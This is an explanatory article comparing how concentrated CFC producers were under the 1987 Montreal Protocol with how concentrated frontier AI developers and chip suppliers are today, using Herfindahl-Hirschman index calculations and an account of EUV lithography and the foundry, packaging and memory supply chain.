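# Concentration of frontier AI developers and chip suppliers compared with the CFC producers of the 1980s

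## The comparison and what it claims

Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments ended almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In the 1980s a small group of chemical companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs, and accounts of the treaty often cite this as one reason it worked. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also comes from a few companies, and the chips it needs come from a handful of suppliers, including the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. Some writers infer that governments could bring AI under control in much the same way. Whether they are right depends on how concentration affected the ozone treaty and on which AI companies one counts.

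### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs began as a safety improvement. In 1928 Thomas Midgley of General Motors was looking for a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison people. As EIA's *Four before Forty* (2025) recounts, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont soon produced CFCs under the name Freon, and CFC use spread from refrigerators to spray cans and foams. Electronics firms later used them to clean circuit boards.

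The stability that made CFCs safe indoors also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, because almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. There they release chlorine that destroys ozone. The stratosphere holds about 90 per cent of the atmosphere's ozone. According to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, this ozone shields the surface from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

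The chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina pointed out the danger in 1974. Four years later the United States banned nearly all use of CFCs in aerosols, and a few other countries followed in whole or in part. These bans reduced production only temporarily. According to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a study for the US Department of Energy, companies reporting to the American trade association made 812,522 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1974 and less than 600,000 in 1982. By 1987 they made 806,476 tonnes, mainly because other countries and other applications used more. In 1985, scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", and governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits. The Protocol, which set limits, followed on 16 September 1987.

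Its designers had to choose where to intervene. Less than 2 per cent of CFCs escape during manufacture; the rest leak out when people use, test or throw away the products. McDonald explains that negotiators thought these users too scattered to monitor, and so put the limits on what each country produced, consumed and traded. The treaty does not cap each chemical separately. It weights every tonne by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), a scale on which CFC-11 counts as 1, and caps the total for the group:

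controlled production = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ODP)

CFC-113 has an ozone depletion potential (ODP) of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80 ODP tonnes, and a country may make more of one CFC if it makes less of another. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 ODP tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80, regardless of how much was actually used there.

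The treaty's original limits were modest. They held CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by up to ten years. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop selling to them from 1993, which gave countries without their own CFC plants a strong reason to join.

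Those terms would not have saved the ozone layer. In the projections in NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, the 1987 limits and the first amendment, agreed in London in 1990, only slow the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine. The level first falls with the amendment agreed in Copenhagen in 1992. The London meeting had set a complete phase-out of CFCs, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, and had created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones to make the change. The Copenhagen meeting moved the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. A clause on "adjustments" made it easier to bring dates forward. EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* explains that members can agree on faster cuts for chemicals already on the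 list, and that the new dates bind every country that has ratified the treaty. Permitted production of CFCs ended worldwide in January 2010, with very small exemptions. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol* puts the overall reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent compared with 1990.

Membership in the Montreal Protocol also grew slowly. McDonald counted 41 signatories in 1989, when China and India had still not joined, and the treaty did not reach universal ratification until 2009. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode that offers the protocol as a lesson for AI, wrongly says that all 198 nations signed it together in 1987.

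### How an AI model comes about

AI also starts in factories, although the final product is a computer file. A company such as Nvidia or Google designs an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the calculations of training and running models. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures it. The foundry needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on the silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. A hyperscaler, a very large data centre owner such as Microsoft or Amazon, installs the chips by the tens of thousands and supplies power and cooling. A frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that works at or near the highest current AI capability, rents or owns that computing power and trains a model on it.

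Training passes enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run one copy of the model on far less hardware than the developer needed to train it.

According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Belfield thought another such jump was possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, 5 gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Goldstein and Salib (2026) report in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that economists liken AI to a railway, because training a model costs a great deal but answering each further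 question costs very little.

The largest physical difference between the two industries is that a developer makes a set of model weights once and can then copy it at almost no cost, while a chemical plant has to manufacture every tonne of CFC. When the plant closes, the supply from it stops. Some developers keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone may download and alter.

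### Which AI firm corresponds to a CFC maker

DuPont decided which chemicals to make, owned plants that made them and sold the output. In AI, separate companies often fill these roles, though Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains models. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* calls the arrangement a "vertical stack", in which the output of one layer is an input to another, and a regulator could intervene at several layers.

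AI developers are the most natural match for the CFC producers, because they make the thing that may do harm. On this reading, a limit on what companies may train or release corresponds to a limit on CFC production. The match is imperfect because the Montreal Protocol limited how much was produced each year and could lower that limit in steps. Halving a year's CFC production roughly halves the damage, but a model release has no obvious equivalent of a partial cut.

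Cloud companies, which own the data centres, are another candidate for the counterpart to CFC producers. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international laboratory should do all advanced AI research, and that governments should require cloud companies to block every training run above 10^24 FLOP anywhere else. That threshold is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so it would have covered models already on sale. According to the paper, cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host, for billing and to enforce their own terms. But unlike a CFC plant, a data centre does mostly harmless work. To stop only the forbidden training runs, an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing, which is harder than telling whether a factory is running.

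The hardware suppliers, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, are the group with the fewest firms. The ozone treaty is the weakest precedent for controlling them, because it capped the finished chemicals and largely left earlier stages of production alone. Manufacturers made CFCs from carbon tetrachloride, itself an ozone-depleting substance, and McDonald observed that its use as a raw material was outside the controls and would probably stay there. The Protocol's closest equivalent to a chip export control is a provision that discouraged members from providing CFC production technology, or loans for new plants, to countries outside the treaty. Belfield's proposal to bar advanced chips from any state without certified regulation of its AI developers is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cutting off new chips would also leave the installed ones working.

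The comparison therefore depends on which kind of company is being counted. Someone who cites ASML to show how few firms there are, and then OpenAI to show who could agree to stop, has switched from a chip-equipment supplier to an AI developer partway through the argument.

### Opposite conclusions from the same fact

On the Montreal Protocol's 37th anniversary, Dlal (2024) praised it in an Effective Altruism Forum post as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that ozone depletion had been an exceptionally easy problem, with a heavily concentrated industry, very few plants and simple technological substitutes, and that people misread the treaty as an encouraging precedent for much harder problems such as climate change and AI. Another commenter replied that AI is heavily concentrated too, with a handful of frontier laboratories all in one country,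 and that pausing them for a little while would not be that hard.

Both commenters think concentration makes a problem easier, but they disagree about whether AI is an easy case. The reply is only a partial answer, because it matches one of the three features on the list and does not address the substitutes, which gave CFC makers something else to sell. The commenter who replied also speaks only of a temporary pause, and expressly does not say that one would be wise or would solve the problem of making AI safe. The remark about one country describes the field as its author saw it in 2024, and Chinese developers are the obvious test of it.

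The same combination of features comes up in the debate about climate change. CEC Houston's *Finding Hope in the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports the environmental engineer Daniel Cohan's view that a few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, that these were a negligible part of their business, and that replacements came quickly, whereas fossil fuels supply about 80 per cent of the world's energy. If Cohan is right, it is difficult to say how much the small number of firms contributed to Montreal's success, because the other two advantages were present at the same time.

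Belfield treats concentration as a reason for hope and goes further than the forum reply, finding the AI supply chain more concentrated than the one for fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). This finding is more about chips and the equipment used to make them than about AI laboratories.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for treating AI like CFCs needs five claims:

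1. A few firms in a few countries made nearly all CFCs.
2. AI depends on equally few.
3. They will stay few for as long as control is needed.
4. Stopping the producers stops the hazard.
5. A small number of producers makes agreement easier.

Premises 1 and 2 can be checked by counting, and by themselves establish only that the industries look alike. The forum exchange is almost entirely about these two premises. How much the similarity matters depends on the other three, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Governments might, for instance, impose controls on a few companies that would never have agreed to them, in which case premise 5 matters less than it seems. If premise 4 is false, even a perfect agreement among the producers would achieve little.

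Premise 3 is about time. Belfield concedes that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for giant data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues saw the same weakness in 2023 and suggested lowering the FLOP threshold as methods improve. That would keep the dangerous models inside the rule, but it would also bring in more developers and so reduce the advantage of having few. The economic arguments are mixed. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* describes fierce price competition among the leading laboratories, but also rising fixed costs that could push the industry towards concentration. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly at all.

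Premise 4 was close to true of CFCs, though with a long delay. Old refrigerators and insulating foam keep leaking after production ends, and NOAA does not expect stratospheric chlorine and bromine to return to their 1980 level until about 2066. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), although the long-term recovery remains on track. But the leaks come from a finite stock, whereas people can keep copying published model weights for as long as they have computers to run them.

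As for premise 5, a small group can bargain more easily than a large one, but its members can also watch each other more closely and race harder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) starts from such a race among a few companies. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that development should slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Only competition has much to do with the number of companies.

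## How concentrated CFC production was in 1986

People who say that few producers made CFCs may mean any of four things:

- Few firms made them.
- The largest firms had large shares of the output, however many small ones there were.
- Few governments had jurisdiction over the plants.
- Few other firms could have started production if the existing makers had stopped.

In 1986, the baseline year for the Montreal Protocol's limits, few companies made CFCs, and very few governments had authority over them. Market shares were only moderately concentrated, however, and new producers could and did enter. A market can be concentrated in some of these ways and not others. For example, a hundred firms in one country all answer to a single government, and a company that is the only maker of a product may lose that position if any chemical company could copy the product.

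### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all producers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first producer's share in per cent and n is the number of producers. The index is 100² = 10,000 for a single supplier and 10 × 10² = 1,000 for ten equal suppliers. Squaring gives the large producers most of the weight. If one of eleven firms has 90 per cent of a market and the others have 1 per cent each, the index is 8,110. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would yield the same value, about 1.2 in this example. The US merger guidelines of the 1980s treated a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

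### The companies

Five companies made CFCs in the United States: DuPont, Allied-Signal, Pennwalt, Kaiser and Racon. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) of the U.S. rule implementing the treaty counts seven firms, including the makers of halons, fire-extinguishing chemicals that the treaty limits separately. According to McDonald, DuPont and Allied-Signal were the two largest CFC makers, Pennwalt was third and Racon was last.

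The main makers in Western Europe were ICI in Britain, Atochem in France, Hoechst and Kali-Chemie in West Germany, Montedison in Italy and Akzo in the Netherlands. In Japan they included Daikin, Asahi Glass, Showa Denko and a joint venture between DuPont and Mitsui. With the five US producers, that makes fifteen companies, and there were some smaller ones. The United States, the European Community and Japan made 82 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986, so fifteen to twenty companies probably accounted for about four-fifths of the total. The state owned the plants in the Soviet Union and China.

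The number of plants is harder to establish. Twenty-two countries produced CFCs in 1986. There were at least 30 plants if each American, Japanese and West German company named above had its own plant in its home country and every other producing country had at least one.

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. Its world share had probably fallen by 1986. In 1974, according to EPA, American plants made 376,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, or 46 per cent of the output recorded by the industry's trade association. McDonald's figures for 1986 are 238,000 of 749,000 tonnes, or 32 per cent. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the shift to the American ban on CFCs in aerosols. They say American makers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the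 ban, while European firms kept selling to spray-can fillers.

Half of 46 per cent is 23 per cent, so in the mid-1970s DuPont's American plants alone could have given it nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. Half of 32 per cent is only 16 per cent, so the company would have needed large plants abroad to hold a quarter of the market in 1986.

For American customers, though, the national share mattered more than the world share. CFCs were cheap but costly to ship, so makers built their plants near large markets. If DuPont still had half of American output in 1986 and the other four companies split the rest equally, the HHI for the United States was 50² + 4 × 12.5² = 3,125, which is highly concentrated under the merger guidelines. The HHI would be higher if the four companies had unequal shares or DuPont had a larger one.

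By 1989 Atochem had bought Racon, one of the five American makers, and Atochem's parent, Elf Aquitaine, had offered to buy another, Pennwalt. American competition officials were reviewing the offer. If the purchase went through, the five makers would have four owners, one of them controlled by the French government, which McDonald notes held 58 per cent of Elf Aquitaine.

### Production by country

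Nobody outside a few offices could have calculated the world's HHI when the treaty began. Governments had to report their 1986 production to UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, which at first kept the figures confidential. It later published them country by country, in ODP tonnes:

| Country | 1986 production (ODP tonnes) | Share of world (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 311,021 | 29.0 | 841 |
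| Germany | 123,653 | 11.5 | 133 |
| Japan | 119,998 | 11.2 | 125 |
| Russia | 105,296 | 9.8 | 96 |
| United Kingdom | 102,014 | 9.5 | 91 |
| France | 71,018 | 6.6 | 44 |
| Italy | 56,656 | 5.3 | 28 |
| Netherlands | 42,331 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Spain | 33,728 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Canada | 19,104 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Australia | 15,385 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Greece | 14,045 | 1.3 | 2 |
| China | 11,540 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Nine others | 46,505 | 4.3 | 3 |
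| World | 1,072,296 | 100 | 1,395 |

The last column adds up to an HHI of about 1,395, which is moderate. Seven countries of equal size would give nearly the same value. The United States supplies 841 of the 1,395 points. (UNEP's table for 1997 gives a smaller 1986 total, 1,058,251, because it leaves out Greece. Using that total would raise the index to about 1,430.)

The makers did not publish their shares of production, so an index for companies can only be estimated roughly. One estimate assumes that every country outside the United States had a single maker, which exaggerates concentration in places such as Japan and West Germany. It also assumes that DuPont made half of American output and the other four companies an eighth each. The American contribution then falls from 841 points to 263, and the world index to about 820. If DuPont instead made a quarter of world production, the index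 would be about 1,230. Mergers and plants abroad could raise either figure somewhat, but on these assumptions the world's CFC makers were no more than moderately concentrated as companies, and the American market was much more concentrated than the world market.

Gaps in the figures affect this result. Before UNEP released its numbers, researchers relied on the trade association's statistics, which covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12 and only the companies that chose to report, mainly American, European and Japanese firms. The Soviet Union and China were missing. The best Soviet figures McDonald could find were for 1975, when the country used an estimated 38,510 tonnes of the two chemicals. UNEP's table lists production of 105,296 ODP tonnes of all CFCs for Russia in 1986 and none for the other former Soviet republics it includes. About a tenth of world production had therefore been missing from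 the data available to outsiders.

Leaving out the other CFCs distorted the picture as well, most of all for Japan, whose electronics industry used large amounts of CFC-113. McDonald has Japanese shipments for 1986 by chemical, which makes it possible to test UNEP's figure. Multiplying each amount by its ozone-depleting potential gives:

29,401 × 1.0 (CFC-11) + 38,203 × 1.0 (CFC-12) + 63,578 × 0.8 (CFC-113) + 1,613 × 1.0 (CFC-114) + 130 × 0.6 (CFC-115) = 120,157 ODP tonnes

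UNEP's figure is 119,998. The two figures differ by about 0.1 per cent, although one measures shipments and the other production. CFC-11 and CFC-12 make up only 67,604 of Japan's 132,925 unweighted tonnes, so the trade association's statistics would have left out almost half of the country's output by weight.

No similar check is available for the Soviet or Chinese figures, which come from government reports. UNEP's table also uses 1990s borders, so it lists a single Germany. Any East German output included in that figure would slightly inflate the European Community's 1986 share, because only West Germany was a member then.

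### How many governments

Counting countries individually overstates how many parties had to agree. The treaty lets a regional organisation such as the European Community act as a single member, with a production limit equal to the sum of its members' limits. Those members may shift production among themselves. The seven Community countries that made CFCs in UNEP's table together produced 443,446 ODP tonnes, or 41.4 per cent of the world total. Treating them as one producer raises the HHI from 1,395 to about 2,780, the same concentration as a market with fewer than four producers of equal size.

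The Community, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union together made 91 per cent of all CFCs. If the Community's members are counted separately, it takes nine countries to reach 90 per cent. Production therefore looks moderately concentrated by country but highly concentrated by treaty member, which is the more relevant count for a negotiation. Still, the Community's twelve governments had to agree before it could join, and only some of them had CFC makers to protect.

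The rule for bringing the treaty into force gave the largest economies further weight. It required ratification by at least eleven countries that together represented at least two-thirds of world consumption. On UNEP's figures, the United States, the Community and Japan accounted for 69 per cent of CFC consumption in 1986, or 67 per cent when halons are included, so the three could meet the consumption test on their own. If the United States had stayed out, countries with about 94 per cent of the remaining consumption would have had to ratify.

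Many other countries depended on imports. In 1986 the developing countries that were later given extra time to phase out CFCs used 131,023 ODP tonnes of them and made only 56,068. Just under a fifth of world production was exported, despite the cost of transport. A few governments therefore controlled most of the world's plants and much of the supply to countries without their own.

### Why the treaty limits makers and not users

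Concentration among makers mattered most when negotiators chose whom to regulate. US figures support McDonald's explanation that users were too scattered to monitor. EPA had to monitor five CFC makers and about 14 importers, including those that dealt in halons. It thought 40,000 or more firms might be using CFCs. These included foam factories, electronics firms, hospitals that sterilised equipment and garages that serviced car air conditioners.

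EPA estimated the administrative cost of two approaches through the end of the first year of operation. If it gave production and import quotas to CFC makers and importers, industry would spend $2.4 million on paperwork and reporting. If it regulated users directly, industry would spend $349 million, about 145 times as much. EPA's own costs would be about $3 million under quotas and $24 million under direct regulation of users.

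The estimate for users covers only three applications: 100 foam-packaging plants, 150 sterilisation facilities and 20,000 large car air-conditioning shops. EPA warned that meeting the treaty's limits might take more rules than these three. But it also assumed that many of the firms would have to install equipment and submit compliance plans, and it acknowledged that bans would be much cheaper to police. Some of the gap therefore comes from the kind of rule EPA chose for its estimate, though 20,000 shops would be hard to inspect under any rule.

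The treaty's limit on national consumption avoids the same difficulty, because a government can calculate the total from producers' and customs records without visiting any users.

A second argument for capping total production was that a cap covers every use. Ambler (1986), in *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, a British trade ministry paper for a UNEP workshop, pointed out that a ban on one use leaves every other use free to grow. Growth in other uses had offset much of the effect of the 1970s aerosol bans.

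Ambler also argued that a cap would achieve the same cut at a lower cost. If a government wants to reduce CFC use by a third, it could ban an application that accounts for a third of use, but this would eliminate that application's most valuable uses along with its trivial ones. Under a cap, the price of CFCs rises until the least valuable uses in every application disappear, and the government does not need to know which they are. This argument assumes that users respond to price. EPA worried that some firms would keep buying CFCs even when they had cheap ways to use less, and considered adding specific rules for such industries.

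British officials had a reason to like this conclusion. The European Community had already agreed not to expand its CFC production capacity, and a worldwide capacity cap would have extended that policy. But Ambler's point that enforcement costs least where there are few producers does not depend on British interests, and EPA's estimates supported it two years later.

CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that EPA saw little need to distinguish between a tonne that escapes at once from a spray can and a tonne that leaks from a refrigerator years later. Production was therefore a good proxy for eventual emissions.

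The small number of CFC makers made the cap easy to enforce but also gave those makers more power over the market. When a quota makes CFCs scarce, their price rises, and the makers and importers that hold the quotas collect the difference. EPA estimated that users would pay them an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000, in 1985 dollars. It also feared that the extra profit would give makers a reason to delay substitutes. Auctioning the quotas would have sent the money to the Treasury, but with so few bidders EPA saw a risk of collusion or domination by one firm. Ambler took that risk less seriously, since collusion might raise costs without raising the cap.

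### Who else could make CFCs

Ease of entry is the hardest of the four meanings to measure, because shares of current output do not show whether other firms could start producing. EPA expected no new American producers, because a CFC plant was expensive and nobody would want to build one just as the government began to reduce permitted production. It thought a black market in CFCs was unlikely for the same reason. This argument applies only to new plants in countries that enforced the treaty, not to existing plants elsewhere or to countries that could still expand production legally.

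Several governments had restricted capacity before the treaty. EPA reports that Brazil had capped it, Portugal had banned production, and Japan discouraged any increase in capacity for the two main CFCs. Ambler noted that tradable permits would have added another barrier, because a newcomer would have to buy permits as well as build a plant. All these obstacles came from law, so governments could remove them.

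The technical obstacles were lower. Ambler lists the main inputs as fluorspar, sulphuric acid, carbon tetrachloride and chlorine, which many chemical industries could make or buy. By 1986 Venezuela, India and both Koreas made CFCs, though each had less than half a per cent of world production. McDonald identified Taiwan as a likely newcomer. It made no CFCs, but Formosa Plastics planned to start in 1989. In November 1987, two months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, Taiwan's government had removed CFCs from its list of products for industry to develop, but the company had kept its plan.

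None of these producers has much effect on the 1986 HHI. Removing India, which made 2,202 ODP tonnes, would change it by a few points, and China contributes about one point directly. Yet by 1997 China was the world's largest CFC producer and India the second largest.

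## Single suppliers in the AI chip supply chain

In 1986 a chemical company that wanted to start making CFCs could buy the ingredients from many suppliers, and no single foreign firm could stop it by refusing an order. A company that wants to make frontier AI accelerators today needs memory chips that only three firms make in quantity. It also needs a foundry equipped with EUV machines, which only ASML sells, and nearly all such companies use TSMC.

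### Chokepoints, market shares and bottlenecks

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that everyone needs, that very few firms can perform, and that others could not replace for years. A firm can have a large market share without controlling a chokepoint. Suppose one company sells 90 per cent of a product because it charges slightly less than a dozen rivals, each of which could multiply its output within months. If a government closed that company, the shortage would be brief. DuPont's position in the 1980s was closer to this example than to a chokepoint, because newcomers such as Formosa Plastics were still planning to enter the market.

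To find a chokepoint, one has to imagine that a supplier stops work tomorrow and ask when its customers could get something equivalent elsewhere.

A chokepoint differs from a bottleneck, which is the step whose capacity currently limits total output. A supplier can remove a bottleneck by building more capacity, but a chokepoint can exist even when the supplier has capacity to spare. News reports about chip shortages mostly describe bottlenecks.

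### Designing an accelerator

Nvidia is the best-known company in the chain and probably the easiest of the dominant firms to replace. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reports industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80 per cent of the market for high-end data-centre AI chips. That share alone gives an HHI of at least 6,400, or 6,800 if a single rival had the rest. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, its ready-made software for programming the chips. A company that has built its products on CUDA has to rework its code before it can use another maker's hardware, even if that hardware is cheaper or faster.

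Other designers already sell or use working alternatives. AMD sells accelerators, Amazon designs its own, and Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which supplies the finished chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100 equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the same figure for the H100. Most of Epoch's estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two, and real performance can fall short of the specification, but Google has clearly become a large supplier.

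New chip designers are still entering the market. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Broadcom's chief executive says the newest TPU equals or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin, though he has a clear interest in making that claim.

If Nvidia stopped supplying chips, its customers would face a severe shortage and have to rewrite much of their software. But its rivals have finished designs and could take over much of its manufacturing capacity, because TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A monopoly in chip design would matter much more if each designer had its own factories.

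### How an EUV machine works

A foundry builds chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, one layer at a time. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, and then etches or fills the areas that the pattern marks out. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

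The best machines of the previous type use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. With k₁ at 0.3, they can print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have a lower NA, 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so at the same k₁ they can print a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres. Chip generation names such as "3 nm" no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. A foundry can print finer lines with a DUV machine by splitting one layer over several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of misalignment.

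The light is difficult to produce and handle. Ordinary lamps and lasers cannot generate 13.5-nanometre light at the power a factory needs. ASML's machine therefore shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a human hair, through a vacuum every second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits light at the right wavelength.

Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and mirrors have to do the work of lenses. Even the mirrors absorb much of it. Each consists of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70 per cent of what reaches it. After ten mirrors the remaining fraction is

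0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or less than 3 per cent. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, while the tin debris it creates must not settle on the nearest mirror. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and is ASML's only supplier of them. Their surfaces can deviate from the intended shape by less than the width of an atom. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. Meanwhile the machine moves the wafer at high speed and lines up each new layer with the one below to within a nanometre or two.

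These problems are hard to solve one at a time, because poorer mirrors require a brighter source and a brighter source does more damage to the mirrors. A competitor would also need suppliers equivalent to Zeiss and Trumpf. Only a handful of companies buy EUV machines, and one of them would have to be willing to put an unproven machine into a factory that cost tens of billions of dollars.

ASML delivered its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV only around 2019. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older lithography, gave up on the technology. In 2012 ASML's three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in the company and helped pay for the research. A newcomer now would know that the approach works and could hire people with experience of it, so it might need less time than ASML did, but it would still need many years.

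ASML has 100 per cent of the market for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so the HHI is 10,000. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that some analysts think other methods could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently.

### Manufacture and packaging

TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9 per cent and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4. These three shares contribute about 5,320 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding the squares of all firms' shares. The remaining 16.2 per cent belongs to foundries smaller than SMIC,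 which can add at most about 90 points.

*Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a TSMC share of only 44 per cent for the same year, because the market research firm IDC uses a wider definition that includes companies making their own non-memory chips. This would reduce TSMC's contribution to the HHI from 5,256 to 1,936. Both definitions include many older chips for cars and household appliances, which have little bearing on AI. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of manufacturing on the advanced processes that accelerators need at about 90 per cent, which makes the HHI at least 8,100.

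TSMC has two technically capable rivals, Intel and Samsung, but they have little of the business. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was not due until the third. According to DRAMeXchange, demand for AI chips kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked in the second quarter, and its revenue grew by 12.1 per cent to nearly $40.2 billion. Samsung's foundry revenue grew by 1.8 per cent to $3.26 billion.

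A foundry that can make a chip cannot necessarily make millions of them. A new plant takes years to build, and its owner then has to raise the yield (the proportion of chips that work), largely by learning from production. A customer that changes foundries must also adapt its design to the new process. Samsung and Intel could eventually replace part of TSMC's output, but they would also need ASML's machines.

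After TSMC makes the processor, a packaging step joins it to the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and several stacks of memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes this step as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output.

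TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to Epoch, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000. According to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, the shortage also led customers to place orders with the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and increased interest in EMIB, Intel's alternative. The market research firm TrendForce expects the shortage to ease slightly by 2027. Advanced packaging has been a serious bottleneck, but it is a weaker chokepoint than chip manufacture because other packaging suppliers are already beginning to replace TSMC.

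Manufacturing itself limited AI much less in 2025. The four designers used about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic production, while phones, personal computers and networking equipment accounted for most of the rest. AI companies could get more by outbidding those customers. A government that tried to stop AI by cutting off all supply from TSMC or ASML would mostly stop the production of other things.

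ASML has the tightest monopoly in the chain, but a halt in its sales would take the longest to affect chip supply, unless it also withheld maintenance. Epoch estimates that TSMC finishes the processor about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. If TSMC's plants stopped, new accelerators would run out after roughly four months. If ASML stopped selling machines, the ones already installed could go on making chips for years, although they need ASML's spare parts and engineers.

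### High-bandwidth memory

An accelerator can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the gap by stacking memory chips on top of one another, connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and placing the stack right next to the processor. Only three companies sell it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of revenue:

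| Company | Q2 2025 (%) | Q1 2026 (%) | Q2 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64 | 58 | 50 |
| Samsung | 15 | 21 | 33 |
| Micron | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| HHI | 4,762 | 4,246 | 3,913 |

The index fell by more than 800 points in a year, although the number of suppliers stayed at three. Customers gained some bargaining power, but a government that wanted to control HBM would still have had to deal with the same three companies.

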